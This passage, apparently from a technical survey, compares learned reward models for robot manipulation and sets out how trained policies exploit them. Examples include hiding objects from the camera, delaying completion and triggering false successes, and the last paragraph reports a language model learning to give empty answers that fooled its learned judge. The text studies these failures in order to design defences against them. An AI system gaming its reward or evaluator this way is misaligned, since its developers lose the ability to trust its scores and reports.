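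Two details of the setup favour DEMO3. The demonstrations came from an agent trained on handwritten dense rewards and the simulator's full state, so someone had already written the reward that the method is supposed to make unnecessary. Human demonstrations would avoid this, but López Escoriza and colleagues didn't test them. For each task, they also used the smallest number of demonstrations, between 5 and 100, with which the best method could solve it. This gave DEMO3 an advantage over its competitors on the tasks where it was the best method.

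DEMO3's test of how many stages a task needs agrees only partly with the DrS results. On stacking cubes and inserting a peg, DEMO3 did nearly as well with two stages as with a handwritten dense reward, whereas DrS lost some efficiency when it went from three stages to two. DEMO3 gets more help from demonstrations, which may make up for a missing stage.

### A rival method without stages

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SLOPE*, ran DEMO3 again as a baseline for their own method, which needs only the success signal and demonstrations. They also tested a version of DEMO3 without intermediate stages and rebuilt MoDem on TD-MPC2, so that both used the same underlying algorithm. Their average success rates on ManiSkill were:

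| Method | Intermediate stages | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | No | 0 |
| MoDem, rebuilt | No | 55.0 |
| DEMO3, success signal only | No | 54.8 |
| DEMO3 | Yes | 74.0 |
| SLOPE | No | 92.0 |

The full DEMO3's result is close to the original 76.4%, which suggests that the comparison is fair to DEMO3. But its lead over MoDem shrank from 43 points to 19, so much of the original lead probably came from its newer underlying algorithm. Without the intermediate stages, DEMO3 did no better than MoDem. On these tasks, this kind of learned reward was useful only when combined with stage numbers from the simulator.

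SLOPE's higher score raises the question of whether the stages are necessary at all. The method estimates how much future reward each state is likely to lead to, and uses this estimate Φ to add guidance to the success reward r:

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The policy gains reward when it moves to a more promising state and loses reward when it moves back. Over an endless episode, the discounted sum of these gains and losses is −Φ(s_0), where s_0 is the starting state, whatever the policy does. The policy therefore can't gain in the long run by hovering in a state that looks good, whereas with the DrS formula it can. This guarantee holds only while the estimate Φ stays fixed, and Φ changes during training. SLOPE also makes the estimates slightly optimistic, which keeps the many failures from outweighing a few early successes.

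Li and colleagues argue that handmade stage rewards like those of DEMO3 are prone to exploitation, but they don't document a case. SLOPE also improved when they added stage numbers, so the information is useful even to a method that works without it. SLOPE depends just as much on the final success signal, which is another privileged check in these simulated tasks.

They also report hardware results for DEMO3, which its developers had tested only in simulation. A person judged whether each attempt had succeeded, so DEMO3 presumably had no intermediate stages to use. After about an hour of training, it pressed a button in all 20 test trials but pushed a cube to its target in only 3 and grasped a cube in 4. On the same three tasks, MoDem succeeded in 13, 3 and 7 trials, and SLOPE in 20, 13 and 13.

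## Recognising the stage from images

Where no simulator names the current stage, a stage estimator can infer it from the robot's sensors, mostly its cameras.

*AVID* (2019), an early example, translated videos of people doing the task into images of a robot, then trained one classifier per stage on them. *WoVR+* also has one reward model per stage. With separate models, a designer can add or repair a stage without changing the others, but the system still needs a way to decide which model applies at any moment. The methods below use a single system for the whole task.

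### REDS: matching video to a sentence

REDS, the method of Kim and colleagues, starts from demonstrations in which every frame is labelled with its stage number. The benchmark's code provided the labels for simulated tasks, and human annotators provided them for tasks on a real robot. Each stage also has a short description, such as "a robot arm grabbing the door handle".

The method uses CLIP, a pretrained network that converts images and text into vectors. A small transformer combines the last four images into one vector v, and another small network converts each stage description into a vector e_i. The estimated stage is the one whose e_i has the highest *cosine similarity* with v, meaning the smallest angle to v. A final network computes the reward from v and the chosen e_i, which indicates the stage being scored.

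Training minimises the sum of three losses. One is a contrastive loss, which raises the similarity between each video segment and its correct description relative to the other descriptions.

The EPIC loss (equivalent-policy invariant comparison) makes the learned reward follow the stage number, which Kim and colleagues treat as the correct reward. EPIC is a distance between two reward functions that ignores differences with no effect on the best policy. For rewards that depend only on the state, it comes down to

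D = √((1 − ρ)/2),

where ρ is the correlation between the two rewards over a set of states. The distance is 0 if the rewards rise and fall together, 0.71 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are exact opposites. A reward of 10, 20 and 30 for the three stages of a task is at distance 0 from a reward of 1, 2 and 3. EPIC also ignores a constant added to every reward, although such a constant can decide whether finishing pays when success ends the episode.

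The third loss provides guidance within a stage. It applies whenever a later frame of a demonstration fails to score at least ε higher than an earlier one:

max(0, ε − (R_later − R_earlier)).

Kim and colleagues used this term only on expert demonstrations, because failed attempts don't make steady progress. Setting ε too high made the stage estimates less accurate. Replacing the EPIC loss with ordinary regression, or removing either the progress term or the descriptions, reduced the policies' success in the two simulated tasks where they tested these changes.

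### Teaching REDS what failure looks like

A model trained only on successful demonstrations gets no examples of near misses, such as a gripper closing just beside a handle. Kim and colleagues tested such a model on 50 new expert demonstrations and 50 attempts by partly trained policies. Its precision, the share of its stage predictions that were correct, was 94.5% on the demonstrations but 70.9% on the policies' attempts.

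They therefore trained a policy with the first version of the reward, collected its attempts and retrained the reward model on them. Labelling failures by hand is slow, so they automated it. The model predicts the stage of each frame and compares the frame's similarity score with a threshold for that stage. If the score falls below the threshold at any point, the stage counts as failed, and all remaining frames keep that stage's number. For example, an attempt in which the gripper misses the handle stays at stage 1 until the end, even if the arm then moves as if opening the door.

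The threshold is the 75th percentile of the scores that expert frames receive for the same stage. Three quarters of the expert frames fall below it, so the rule is strongly biased towards marking a stage as failed. Lower percentiles led to worse policies because the rule accepted more false completions. For the real-robot task, Kim and colleagues corrected by hand some stages that had been wrongly marked as failed.

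Retraining raised precision on the policies' attempts to 91.5% and slightly lowered it on demonstrations, to 92.6%. However, the attempts in this test came from policies trained with a handwritten reward, so the 91.5% shows how well REDS classifies ordinary failures, but not failures that a policy has learned because REDS rewards them.

REDS also favours earlier stages when it chooses between descriptions. With k stages, it picks the stage i that maximises

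sim(v, e_i) + η(k − i).

In the real-robot task, k is 6 and η is 0.05. To be selected, a stage has to score 0.05 higher than the one before it, and the last stage has to score 0.25 higher than the first. This margin turns some false positives into false negatives, but it can't help when the images actually look more like the later stage.

### REDS in Meta-World and on a real robot

In eight simulated Meta-World tasks, policies learned faster with REDS than with any of the other learned rewards, including a version of DrS adapted to images. In three of the tasks (opening a drawer, pushing a cube and pulling a coffee cup), REDS outperformed the benchmark's handwritten reward. Each task had 50 demonstrations and four training runs.

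The descriptions also make the reward reusable. Kim and colleagues trained REDS on opening a door and on opening and closing a drawer, then gave it new descriptions for closing a door and closing a window. Without further training, its reward worked about as well on these tasks as one trained on them directly.

These successes didn't require a close match to the handwritten rewards. On new attempts at opening a door, the EPIC distance between REDS and the handwritten reward was 0.49, a correlation of about 0.5. For ORIL, another learned reward, the distance was 0.71, a correlation of about zero. On the real-robot task, the distance between REDS and human stage labels was 0.07, a correlation of about 0.99. These correlations are weak evidence about exploitation, because a rare false positive barely changes them.

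The real-robot task was One Leg from FurnitureBench, a furniture-assembly benchmark. The robot picks up a tabletop, pushes it into a corner, picks up a leg, inserts it into a hole and screws it tight. Kim and colleagues trained REDS on 300 demonstrations and 200 attempts by an imperfect policy. They used a front camera and a wrist camera so that the gripper was less likely to hide the parts. They trained policies on the demonstrations, then trained them further over 150 episodes on the robot. The table gives the average number of completed stages over 20 trials.

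| Reward | Before practice | After 150 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| VIPER | 1.10 | 1.25 |
| DrS, with a person identifying the stage | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| REDS | 1.10 | 2.45 |

VIPER rewards the robot when its video is likely under a video-prediction model trained on demonstrations. It gave lower rewards in later stages, which encouraged the robot to stay in the early ones. REDS also beat an earlier policy that was trained on 500 demonstrations without practice and completed 1.8 stages.

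DrS barely improved even though a person was giving it the stage, probably because its reward was almost flat within each stage, which made it little better than a semi-sparse reward. Kim and colleagues had trained its discriminators only on recorded data, not on the policy's own attempts, to avoid unsafe movements and long training times. The comparison therefore doesn't show that estimating the stage from images is better than knowing it.

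An average of 2.45 also means that most of the improvement came from handling the tabletop and starting on the leg. The result hardly tests insertion and screwing, the stages where REDS has the most trouble. A leg looks nearly the same before and after a quarter turn, and Kim and colleagues report that REDS struggles with such subtle changes. Switching to image features trained on first-person videos of people didn't solve this. Kim and colleagues also expect errors when two stages have similar images and similar descriptions.

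### SARM: labelling progress by stage

Chen and colleagues criticise REDS on the same point, and SARM classifies the stage with a dedicated network instead of comparing images with text. They also object that the REDS reward still rises mostly in steps. SARM aims for a smooth estimate of progress through the whole task.

The main difficulty is labelling progress in the training data. The simplest label is the share of the video that has elapsed, but people take very different amounts of time to flatten a crumpled T-shirt, so the same flattened shirt could be labelled anywhere between 20% and 80% complete.

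SARM's annotators instead mark the start and end of each stage. Chen and colleagues calculate the average share of time ᾱ_k that each stage takes across all demonstrations. A frame in stage k then gets the label

y = P_{k−1} + ᾱ_k τ,

where P_{k−1} is the total share of the earlier stages and τ rises from 0 to 1 during the stage. In one of their datasets, grabbing the shirt, moving it to the centre, flattening it, folding it and putting it in the corner take 5%, 5%, 25%, 55% and 10% of the time. A flattened shirt is therefore always at 0.35, and one halfway through folding is at 0.35 + 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.625. Progress within a stage still depends on elapsed time, but errors no longer carry over from one stage to the next.

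SARM takes as input the first image of the episode and eight more at one-second intervals. During training, Chen and colleagues sometimes append earlier frames in reverse order, so that the model also learns from sequences in which progress is undone. They tested SARM on 36 real attempts at folding, of which 12 succeeded, 12 partly succeeded and 12 failed, and it put 35 in the right category. When trained without the reversed frames, it got only 30 right but had a slightly lower error on human demonstrations, so it would have looked like the better model in a test on demonstrations alone.

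ReWiND, a model that predicts progress without stages, classified 27 of the attempts correctly. The breakdown by category also gives 27 for REDS, but REDS's overall score in the same table corresponds to 21. In one failed attempt, the robot nearly finished folding the shirt, then crumpled it and put it in the corner. ReWiND gave this attempt a high score, while SARM's estimate reflected the failure.

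### Weighting demonstrations instead of rewarding a policy

Chen and colleagues mainly use SARM to decide which parts of a dataset a policy should copy. They calculate how much the estimated progress changes over each sequence of 25 actions. Sequences that raise it by more than 0.01 get a weight of 1, those that lower it get 0, and the rest get a weight in between. The policy then learns to imitate the sequences in proportion to their weights.

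They tested this on 200 hours of T-shirt folding, starting from a pretrained robot policy. The table gives successes in 12 trials after 40,000 training steps.

| Training data | Starting from a flat shirt | Starting from a crumpled shirt |
|---|---|---|
| All demonstrations, equal weights | 1 | 0 |
| Only demonstrations under 2 minutes | 7 | 0 |
| All, weighted by ReWiND | 6 | 3 |
| All, weighted by SARM | 10 | 8 |

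The quality of the reward model matters here, since SARM and ReWiND weighted the same data. But a policy trained by imitation has much less opportunity to exploit the model's errors than one trained by reinforcement learning. Every action comes from a person who was trying to fold the shirt, so the policy can't be rewarded for a trick it discovers itself. The weights are also capped. If SARM mistook a flattened shirt for a folded one, estimated progress would jump by 0.55, but the sequence would get the same weight as one that advanced the task by 0.02.

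Chen and colleagues also ran a small reinforcement learning test in simulation. They used imitation to train a policy to pick up a cube, then improved it for 10,000 steps with a critic that learned from SARM's reward. The policy already had a high success rate, and the aim was to make its movements more precise. This is an easy test for the reward model because the task has only two stages and the starting policy was already competent.

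### SARM2: stages that many tasks share

SARM needs new annotations for every task. *SARM2* avoids much of this labelling by defining stages as elementary actions, such as picking, placing, wiping, folding and inserting. Its 21 actions cover more than 90% of the time in 200 hours of recordings from 100 tasks. The stage estimator was trained on 66 hours of labelled segments, with three hours for each action and three for a null class of rare actions and resets.

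In SARM2, a stage is a kind of action, such as "pick" or "place", rather than a position in the task. A robot clearing plates from a table repeats both actions for every plate, so the action alone doesn't show how much of the task is complete. A second network estimates progress from the images, the task's name and the predicted action. It contains ten small expert networks and uses two at a time, selected partly based on the predicted action.

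On new demonstrations of ten tasks, SARM2 had a mean squared error of 0.020, 44% lower than ReWiND's 0.036. The 80% reduction reported in the paper's abstract roughly matches only the result on the five more familiar tasks, where SARM2's error was 0.006 and ReWiND's was 0.026.

Knowing the action didn't always help by itself. When all actions shared one rule for selecting experts, adding the stage estimator reduced the error on demonstrations from 0.034 to 0.026. But on 36 real attempts at cleaning a whiteboard, it lowered the number classified correctly from 28 to 24. That number rose to 30 only when different groups of actions had their own rules for selecting experts.

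SARM2 also used repeated practice on a real robot. The initial policy made 50 to 100 attempts, which people labelled once so that the reward model could adapt to the robot's mistakes. The robot then alternated between collecting about 100 attempts and improving its policy with rewards from SARM2. People still had to reset the objects. The table shows success after three rounds. The starting policy had already been trained on demonstrations using SARM2's rewards.

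| Reward during practice | Folding flat shorts | Folding crumpled shorts | Cleaning a whiteboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 7/12 | 4/12 | 10/20 |
| Final success only | 7/12 | 2/12 | 11/20 |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | 10/12 | 5/12 | 13/20 |
| SARM2 | 12/12 | 8/12 | 18/20 |

This is better evidence than a test on recordings, because errors in the reward could have made the policy worse from round to round. However, the training limited that risk by penalising the policy for moving away from the pretrained one and by using a reward for the outcome of the whole episode in part of the objective. The experiment therefore doesn't show how reliable SARM2 would be under stronger optimisation.

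### RoboLongR: checking that earlier steps happened

REDS takes four recent images as input, while SARM and SARM2 take the start of the episode and roughly the last six to eight seconds. These inputs may not include an important event. For example, if the task is to put an object in a drawer, a closed drawer looks the same whether or not the object is inside.

*RoboLongR* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a progress model that has a memory of the whole episode. The model uses stages only during training, to generate examples of tasks performed in the wrong order, and doesn't name the stage when the robot runs. In the drawer task, the correct order is opening, placing and closing. Swapping the last two segments produces a video in which the robot closes the drawer before going through the motions of placing the object. The model learns to give normal progress scores up to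 the swap and 0 after it.

No one has to mark the stages to create the segments. The first round of training cuts each demonstration into equal parts, and the second cuts it where the predicted progress curve bends sharply. Some cuts will fall in the middle of a real stage. Swapping segments can also penalise a valid order, for example when either of two cups can go on a table first.

The researchers tested RoboLongR on 180 pairs, each a correct demonstration and the same demonstration with segments swapped. It scored the correct one higher in 90% of pairs, compared with 55% for ReWiND. Because a model might just detect the cuts in an edited video, they also replaced segments with matching ones from other demonstrations. This lowered the average score by only 0.05, while putting segments in the wrong order lowered it by 0.40. The cuts in the two kinds of video weren't identical, so the control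 makes cut detection a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

They then used the score as the reward for policies on 18 simulated tasks that weren't in the reward model's training data. They first trained each policy to imitate 20 demonstrations, then trained it with reinforcement learning for 200,000 steps.

| Training | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| Copying only | 7.8 |
| Practice with final success only | 6.8 |
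| Practice with stage prediction and progress | 20.1 |
| Practice with ReWiND | 22.6 |
| Practice with RoboLongR | 31.8 |

The third row is a version of RoboLongR that learned to predict stage labels instead of learning from swapped segments. It did no better than ReWiND, which has no stages. On these tasks, recognising the current stage was less useful than checking whether the earlier stages had happened. RoboLongR's lead over ReWiND was larger on tasks with a strict order (14.2 points) than on tasks with a flexible order (4.2 points).

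Some failed practice attempts also scored well. Whenever three attempts in a row failed at the same task with a peak score above 0.65, the researchers updated the reward model to lower its scores for all three. Removing this correction reduced average success to 28.4%. The correction requires a reliable success signal, and it also lowers the scores of steps the robot performed properly before failing.

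RoboLongR gives its score as a reward at every step and ends the episode on success without a bonus, so it can reward delay. With the discount factor of 0.99 used here, a policy that stays at a score of 0.9 for 300 steps receives a return of about 86, while one that finishes immediately receives at most 1. The researchers acknowledge this incentive, which may be one reason why success stayed fairly low.

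On a real arm, RoboLongR succeeded in 23 of 40 trials and ReWiND in 10, after ten demonstrations and 120 practice episodes per task. A person who didn't know which method had produced each video judged the results. The largest difference was in the drawer task, where RoboLongR succeeded in 7 of 10 trials and ReWiND in 2.

### What happens when the stage is misread

The effect of a misclassified stage depends on how the method converts its estimate into a training signal. Suppose a robot carries a flattened T-shirt to the corner without folding it, and the estimator classifies this as the last stage. With SARM's labels, estimated progress jumps from 0.35 to 0.90.

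If the policy receives the estimate itself as its reward at every step, as with REDS and RoboLongR, it earns an extra 0.55 per step while the error lasts. Ignoring discounting, that adds 1.1 over 2 steps and 55 over 100 steps. A brief error therefore does little harm, but a position that reliably causes the error can trap the policy, as in the pinned-ball example.

If the reward is the change in the estimate, the policy gains 0.55 once, however long the error lasts, and loses it if the estimate recovers. SARM also bases its weights on changes, but a negative change only reduces the weight to 0, so the losses don't cancel the gains. The policy may therefore copy the sequence containing the error and not the one in which the estimate recovers.

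The opposite error withholds reward for real progress. If REDS can't distinguish a tightened leg from a loose one, the robot gets no extra reward for screwing it in and may never learn to do so. The policy can't exploit this error, but the error can stop it from finishing the task.

Misclassifying an action has a less predictable effect in SARM2, because SARM2 doesn't assign each action a fixed amount of progress. Confusing "wipe" with "place" gives the progress network false information and may activate the wrong experts. The resulting estimate could be too high, too low or nearly unchanged.

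### Human input and online tests

These methods all need human input, but they differ in whether people label demonstrations, label failures or judge the outcome of each attempt.

| Method | What people provide | Use in online training |
|---|---|---|
| REDS | Stage labels for demonstrations, unless code can supply them; one description per stage; some corrected labels for failures | Eight simulated tasks; 150 episodes on a real arm |
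| SARM | Start and end of every stage in 700 folding demonstrations | None on a real robot; mainly weights demonstrations |
| SARM2 | Labelled actions shared across tasks; labels for 50 to 100 attempts at a new task | Three rounds of practice on a real robot |
| RoboLongR | Demonstrations, with some stage annotations; a success signal during practice | 18 simulated tasks; 120 episodes for each of four tasks on a real arm |

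SARM2 needs the most data at first but the least work for each additional task, if its 21 actions cover that task. A new type of robot, such as one that moves around a room, would need a new set of actions. REDS is simpler to set up for a single task whose stages look clearly different.

The online tests show that a learned stage or progress signal can improve a policy on hardware. But the tests were short, and 150 episodes give a policy little time to find a rare false positive and learn to repeat it. Kim and colleagues measured the precision of REDS on attempts by other policies, but not on attempts by the policies trained against its final version.

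## How policies fool success classifiers and what retraining achieves

A success classifier is the simplest learned replacement for a simulator's check. It rewards the robot when camera images suggest that the task is complete. To build one, someone collects images of successes and failures and trains a network to tell them apart.

The network can use any difference between the success and failure images. In the pick-and-place example, suppose that every success image shows the gripper high above the table and nearly every failure image shows it lower. A network that responds only to the gripper's height will classify almost all of these images correctly. It will also do well on held-out test images, because they come from the same collection. But none of the images shows an empty gripper at the height of the goal, so the network was never trained to reject one. A policy in training will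 eventually raise its empty gripper, receive a reward and learn to repeat the motion.

*End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) tested fixed classifiers on a real arm with three tasks: pushing a mug onto a coaster, draping a cloth over a box, and putting a book into a gap on a shelf. The resulting policies failed every trial. Singh and colleagues attribute such failures to policies reaching states unlike any in the classifier's training data, where its output can be wrong.

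In some of these states, the camera can't see the gripper or the objects. In *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, Xu and Denil (2019) trained simulated arms with a model that predicted the reward from images. In a lifting task, the policy moved the gripper out of view, and the predicted reward stayed high after the arm had dropped the object. In a stacking task, the policy hid all the objects from the camera. Xu and Denil also trained several models and used the lowest prediction. On a simulated walking task, this helped at first, but performance then fell because none of the models was reliable in the new states.

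Fixed classifiers can work when the scene varies little. In *Reward-Based Environment States for Robot Manipulation Policy Learning*, Mouliets, Ferrané and Cuayáhuitl (2021) trained a simulated humanoid to grab and lift a cube. Their classifiers averaged 98% accuracy on test images, and their best policies succeeded about 97% of the time. The camera's view contained only two cubes on a table, and the policy controlled just four joints, so it had little opportunity to produce an unfamiliar image.

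### High learned reward without success

In *What Matters to You?* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a simulated arm had to push two objects together into a goal region. One reward was a network trained on a simulated person's 150 rankings of videos. After 350 epochs of training, the policy scored highly on this reward, but its true success rate was still near zero. A policy trained on the true reward reached about 70% success, so the task was learnable.

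The network was trained on rankings rather than success labels, but its score also failed to match the outcome. Tian and colleagues mapped which parts of the image most influenced the network and found that it relied heavily on irrelevant areas such as the arm and the background. They don't describe a specific way the policy fooled the network, so the policy may have been following a generally poor reward rather than exploiting one false positive.

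Doubling the number of rankings improved the policy only slightly. A different reward, which used the original 150 rankings to adjust the image features and then compared the robot's video with ten demonstrations, did about as well as the true reward. More data of the same kind is therefore not always the best remedy, although the demonstrations gave the second reward an advantage.

### Adding failures by hand

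The most direct remedy is to add the missing failures to the classifier's training data. Singh and colleagues point out that a fixed set of failures prevents exploitation only if it covers the entire state space, which is impossible with camera images. In practice, people add the failures they expect or have already seen.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (a different group from the one behind *CriticHack*) present a real-robot system that works this way, HIL-SERL, in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They train a binary classifier for each task before reinforcement learning starts, and add false positives and false negatives to its training data. The policies reached near-perfect success on most tasks, including assembling a car dashboard and inserting computer parts, after 1 to 2.5 hours of practice.

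*PAKT*, which builds on HIL-SERL, includes near misses among the failures used to train its classifier, then leaves the classifier unchanged while the policy trains. A near miss might be a memory module that rests in its slot but isn't fully pressed in. Because the classifier is fixed, the rewards stored with old experience stay valid, so the system doesn't have to recompute them as DrS does.

These systems also give the policy less opportunity to exploit the classifier. Training is short, and a person watches the robot and can take over when it does something wrong. Half of each training batch comes from demonstrations and human corrections, which show the policy how to succeed properly. The results show that a classifier trained with carefully chosen failures can be good enough under these conditions, but not that it would remain reliable during days of unsupervised practice.

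The choice of failures still depends on what people think to include. They can easily photograph a badly inserted part but forget to include a robot performing the right action on the wrong object, a failure that became more common in Luo and colleagues' drawer experiment. Kim and colleagues reduced this dependence in REDS by retraining on failures that a policy had produced.

### VICE: the agent's own states as failures

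VICE, from Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, makes this kind of retraining continuous. A user provides only examples of success. The method then repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and collect the states it visits.
2. Train the classifier to separate the success examples from those states.
3. Improve the policy with the updated classifier as its reward.

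If the policy discovers a trick that fools the classifier, it visits the resulting states often. These states soon make up much of the failure data, so the retrained classifier gives them lower scores. No one has to notice or label the trick.

Fu and colleagues compared VICE in simulation with a fixed classifier whose failure examples came from a random policy. The table gives the average final distance to the goal over five runs for the version of each method that rewards success at every step. The true success signal is 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere.

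| Task | Fixed classifier | VICE | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a point through a maze | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Four-legged robot walking to a goal 3 m away | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Arm pushing a cylinder | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

VICE beat the true success signal on two tasks because its score also gives some guidance before the robot reaches the goal. This doesn't mean it was better at recognising success.

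VICE shares a weakness with GAIL, which is that it labels everything the agent does as failure, including real successes. Suppose that training uses equal numbers of success examples and agent states, and that a share u of the agent's states are successes that look just like the examples. The best possible classifier then gives a success state a score of

1/(1 + u).

The ideal classifier's score for a real success is 0.99 when 1% of the agent's states are successes, 0.67 at 50% and 0.5 at 100%. A trick that never appears among the success examples still scores 0, so in theory real successes score higher. Fu and colleagues also include the policy's own action probabilities in the classifier's formula, which in theory keeps the reward informative even when the score approaches 0.5.

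The classifier has to separate two sets of images that increasingly show the same thing. It can still separate them by using irrelevant differences, such as lighting, or by memorising the examples. Xu and Denil observed this with GAIL. As the policy for a lifting task improved, the discriminator kept accepting its training demonstrations but accepted fewer and fewer new demonstrations of the same quality.

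Many examples are harder for a classifier to memorise. Fu and colleagues used 500 success states for the walking robot, 1,000 for the maze and 10,000 for the arm. Collecting 10,000 images of success for a single task on a real robot is a lot of work.

### RAQ: asking a person about the highest-scoring state

Singh and colleagues reduced the number of examples to 80 per task by letting the robot ask for labels during training. Their method, RAQ (reinforcement learning with active queries), starts with an ordinary classifier. At fixed intervals, it asks a person whether the highest-scoring state since the last query is a success. It then adds the answer to the training data and updates the classifier.

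Active learning methods often request labels for the examples on which a classifier is least certain. Singh and colleagues found that this worked less well here. Because the policy is trained to get high scores, the harmful errors are failures to which the classifier gives high scores, and labeling the highest-scoring state is the quickest way to find them.

They also adapted VICE to reuse old experience, which made it practical on a real robot, and combined it with RAQ. The table shows each trained policy's success over 10 trials. Only RAQ and VICE-RAQ used the queries.

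| Task | Practice time | Queries | Fixed classifier | VICE | RAQ | VICE-RAQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug onto coaster | 1.5 hours | 25 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Cloth over box | 4 hours | 50 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Book onto shelf | 3 hours | 75 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

The person labelled less than half a percent of the states the robot visited. The ranking of VICE and RAQ differs between tasks, but this may be partly luck. Singh and colleagues trained five policies with each method in simulation. Results for VICE and RAQ varied widely from run to run, while VICE-RAQ was more consistent by the end of training.

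RAQ alone relies on "no" answers to its queries to identify high-scoring states that are false positives. VICE-RAQ, the combined method, already treats every visited state as a failure, so only "yes" answers add information. Each "yes" adds a real success from the robot's own practice to the positive examples. This counteracts VICE's labelling of such states as failures and makes it harder for the classifier to separate positive and negative examples by irrelevant details.

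RAQ assumes that a person can judge success from the image. That is reasonable for a mug on a coaster, but less so for a grasp, since a weak grasp can look firm. The policy can also exploit a false positive until the next query, and in the mug task queries were 250 steps apart. If the policy has found several ways to fool the classifier by then, the query reveals only one.

The method also failed in later tests by Mu and colleagues. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for checking robot behaviour, observes that evidence of a reward model's resistance to exploitation comes from the model's own developers. Singh and colleagues were also evaluating their own method.

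### Treating the agent's states as unlabelled

Xu and Denil address VICE's mislabelling without requesting more labels. They treat the agent's states as unlabelled, meaning each could be a success or a failure. This is called *positive-unlabelled learning* because only the known successes have labels.

Let u again be the share of successes among the agent's states, and let L be the average classification loss. If every agent state counts as a failure, the loss on them has two parts: a share u comes from real successes with the wrong label, and the rest comes from real failures. The known success examples make it possible to estimate the first part and subtract it. The classifier therefore minimises

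u · L(examples, labelled success) + L(agent's states, labelled failure) − u · L(examples, labelled failure).

The last two terms together estimate the loss on real failures, even though no failures have been labelled. The true loss can't be negative, but a large network can push the estimate below zero by memorising the examples, so Xu and Denil set a lower limit on the estimate.

With the right value of u, a state that occurs only in successes gets a score of 1 however often the policy reaches it, instead of falling towards 0.5. But u is unknown and should rise as the policy improves. Xu and Denil acknowledge this but keep u fixed. In their lifting task, a low value made the classifier reject everything and a high value made it accept everything, while 0.5 worked best. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020), the paper that introduced ORIL, also uses 0.5 throughout.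 If the policy has improved until 90% of its states are successes and u is still 0.5, the best score for a success falls to 0.5/0.9, or 0.56. Early in training, when hardly any states are successes, the same value tends to make the classifier accept too many states as successes.

In simulation, policies trained this way came close to expert performance on lifting and did much better than GAIL on stacking. Xu and Denil used the same idea to fix the reward model that policies had fooled by moving the gripper out of the camera's view. They trained a second classifier to recognise states where the model's predictions were reliable, and set the reward to 0 everywhere else. In the lifting task, this removed the reward as soon as the gripper left the image, and the policy did about as well as one trained on the true reward. These tests isolate the quality of the reward, because the policies received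 the simulator's state rather than images.

Positive-unlabelled learning protects less well than VICE against policies that fool the classifier. Its formula specifies roughly how many of the agent's states are successes, but not which ones. Xu and Denil note that the selection depends on which states the network treats as similar. A false grasp that looks like a real one is therefore among the states most likely to be classified as a success. VICE would eventually lower the false grasp's score because the policy visits it so often, but positive-unlabelled learning might keep rewarding it.

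### High-precision thresholds

Another option is to give the reward only when the classifier is very likely to be right. *Recovery Chaining* (Vats, Jha and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach for robots that must recover from mistakes, such as bumping a box against a shelf. The recovery policy learns to bring the robot to a state from which existing controllers can finish the task. When the policy hands over control, the simulator runs those controllers and gives a reward of 1 if they succeed.

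Running the controllers each time is slow, so a classifier learns to predict the outcome. If it is confident of success, the policy receives the reward immediately. Vats and colleagues limit false positives by using a classifier only if its precision is at least 0.95, continually retraining it on the current policy's data, and running the controllers anyway in a random 20% of the cases where it is confident.

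Retraining is necessary because precision depends on how common successes are, as in the earlier example of a grasp sensor. A classifier with 95% precision when half of the states are successes has only 50% precision when 5% are. Precision would fall further if the policy learned to produce failures that the classifier accepts.

The random checks alone don't remove the incentive to exploit a false positive, because a state that the classifier always accepts still earns a reward in 80% of cases. The checks help by producing correct labels for the next round of retraining. After ten visits to the same false positive, there is an 89% chance that at least one check has exposed it.

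This design depends on a simulator that can determine the true outcome. When the classifier isn't confident, the simulator runs the controllers, so a strict threshold takes more computing time but never withholds a deserved reward. A real robot that relies only on its classifier has no such fallback, so a stricter threshold leaves more successes unrewarded. Early in training, when successes are rare, the policy may then receive too few rewards to learn from.

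Precision also differs from a network's output score. PAKT's threshold of 0.85, for example, doesn't mean that 85% of its rewards are correct. Finding the actual percentage would require checking a sample of the accepted images.

### One false frame in 200

A classifier that checks every frame has many chances to be wrong. Suppose that an episode lasts up to 200 frames, which is 20 seconds at the 10 steps per second of PAKT's policy, and that it ends with a reward of 1 when the classifier first reports success. If the robot never succeeds and the classifier wrongly accepts each frame with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a false success is

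1 − (1 − p)^200.

If a classifier wrongly accepts 0.1% of failure images, the chance of at least one false success in a failed episode is 18%. At 1% the chance is 87%, so a classifier that correctly rejects 99% of failure images would still reward most failed episodes. Keeping the chance below 1% would require an error rate of about one in 20,000 frames.

Ending the episode limits the reward a policy can get from a false positive, but it favours whatever triggers the classifier soonest. With a discount factor of 0.99, a trick that works after 20 steps is worth 0.82, while a real success after 100 steps is worth 0.37. Giving the score as reward at every step can instead encourage delay, as with RoboLongR. Mouliets and colleagues also did this and noticed that shorter episodes earned less reward.

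A common-sense remedy is a hold time, which here means requiring several positive frames in a row. If errors were independent, this would almost eliminate false successes:

| False-positive rate per frame | One frame | Two in a row | Three in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 18% | 0.02% | 0.00002% |
| 1% | 87% | 2% | 0.02% |

But errors in successive frames are not independent, just like the repeated readings in the gold-digging test. The camera's view is nearly the same a tenth of a second later, so a gripper that hid the object probably still hides it.

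Suppose the classifier still wrongly accepts 1% of frames, but its errors come in runs of ten. A new run starts about once in 1,000 frames, so the chance of a false success in 200 frames is roughly 18%, compared with 87% if errors were independent. Requiring three accepted frames in a row hardly lowers that chance, because almost every run is long enough. Assuming independence therefore overestimates the risk when a single accepted frame counts as success, but greatly underestimates it when three in a row are required.

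Both calculations also assume that the policy doesn't learn to exploit the classifier's errors. During training, however, the policy learns to return to positions that the classifier accepts, so the error rate measured on an earlier policy's images no longer applies. In one of the language-model studies that Gupta and Joshi survey, training against a learned judge collapsed in 5 of 10 runs, and 88% of the false positives were empty answers, which the policy had learned to repeat.

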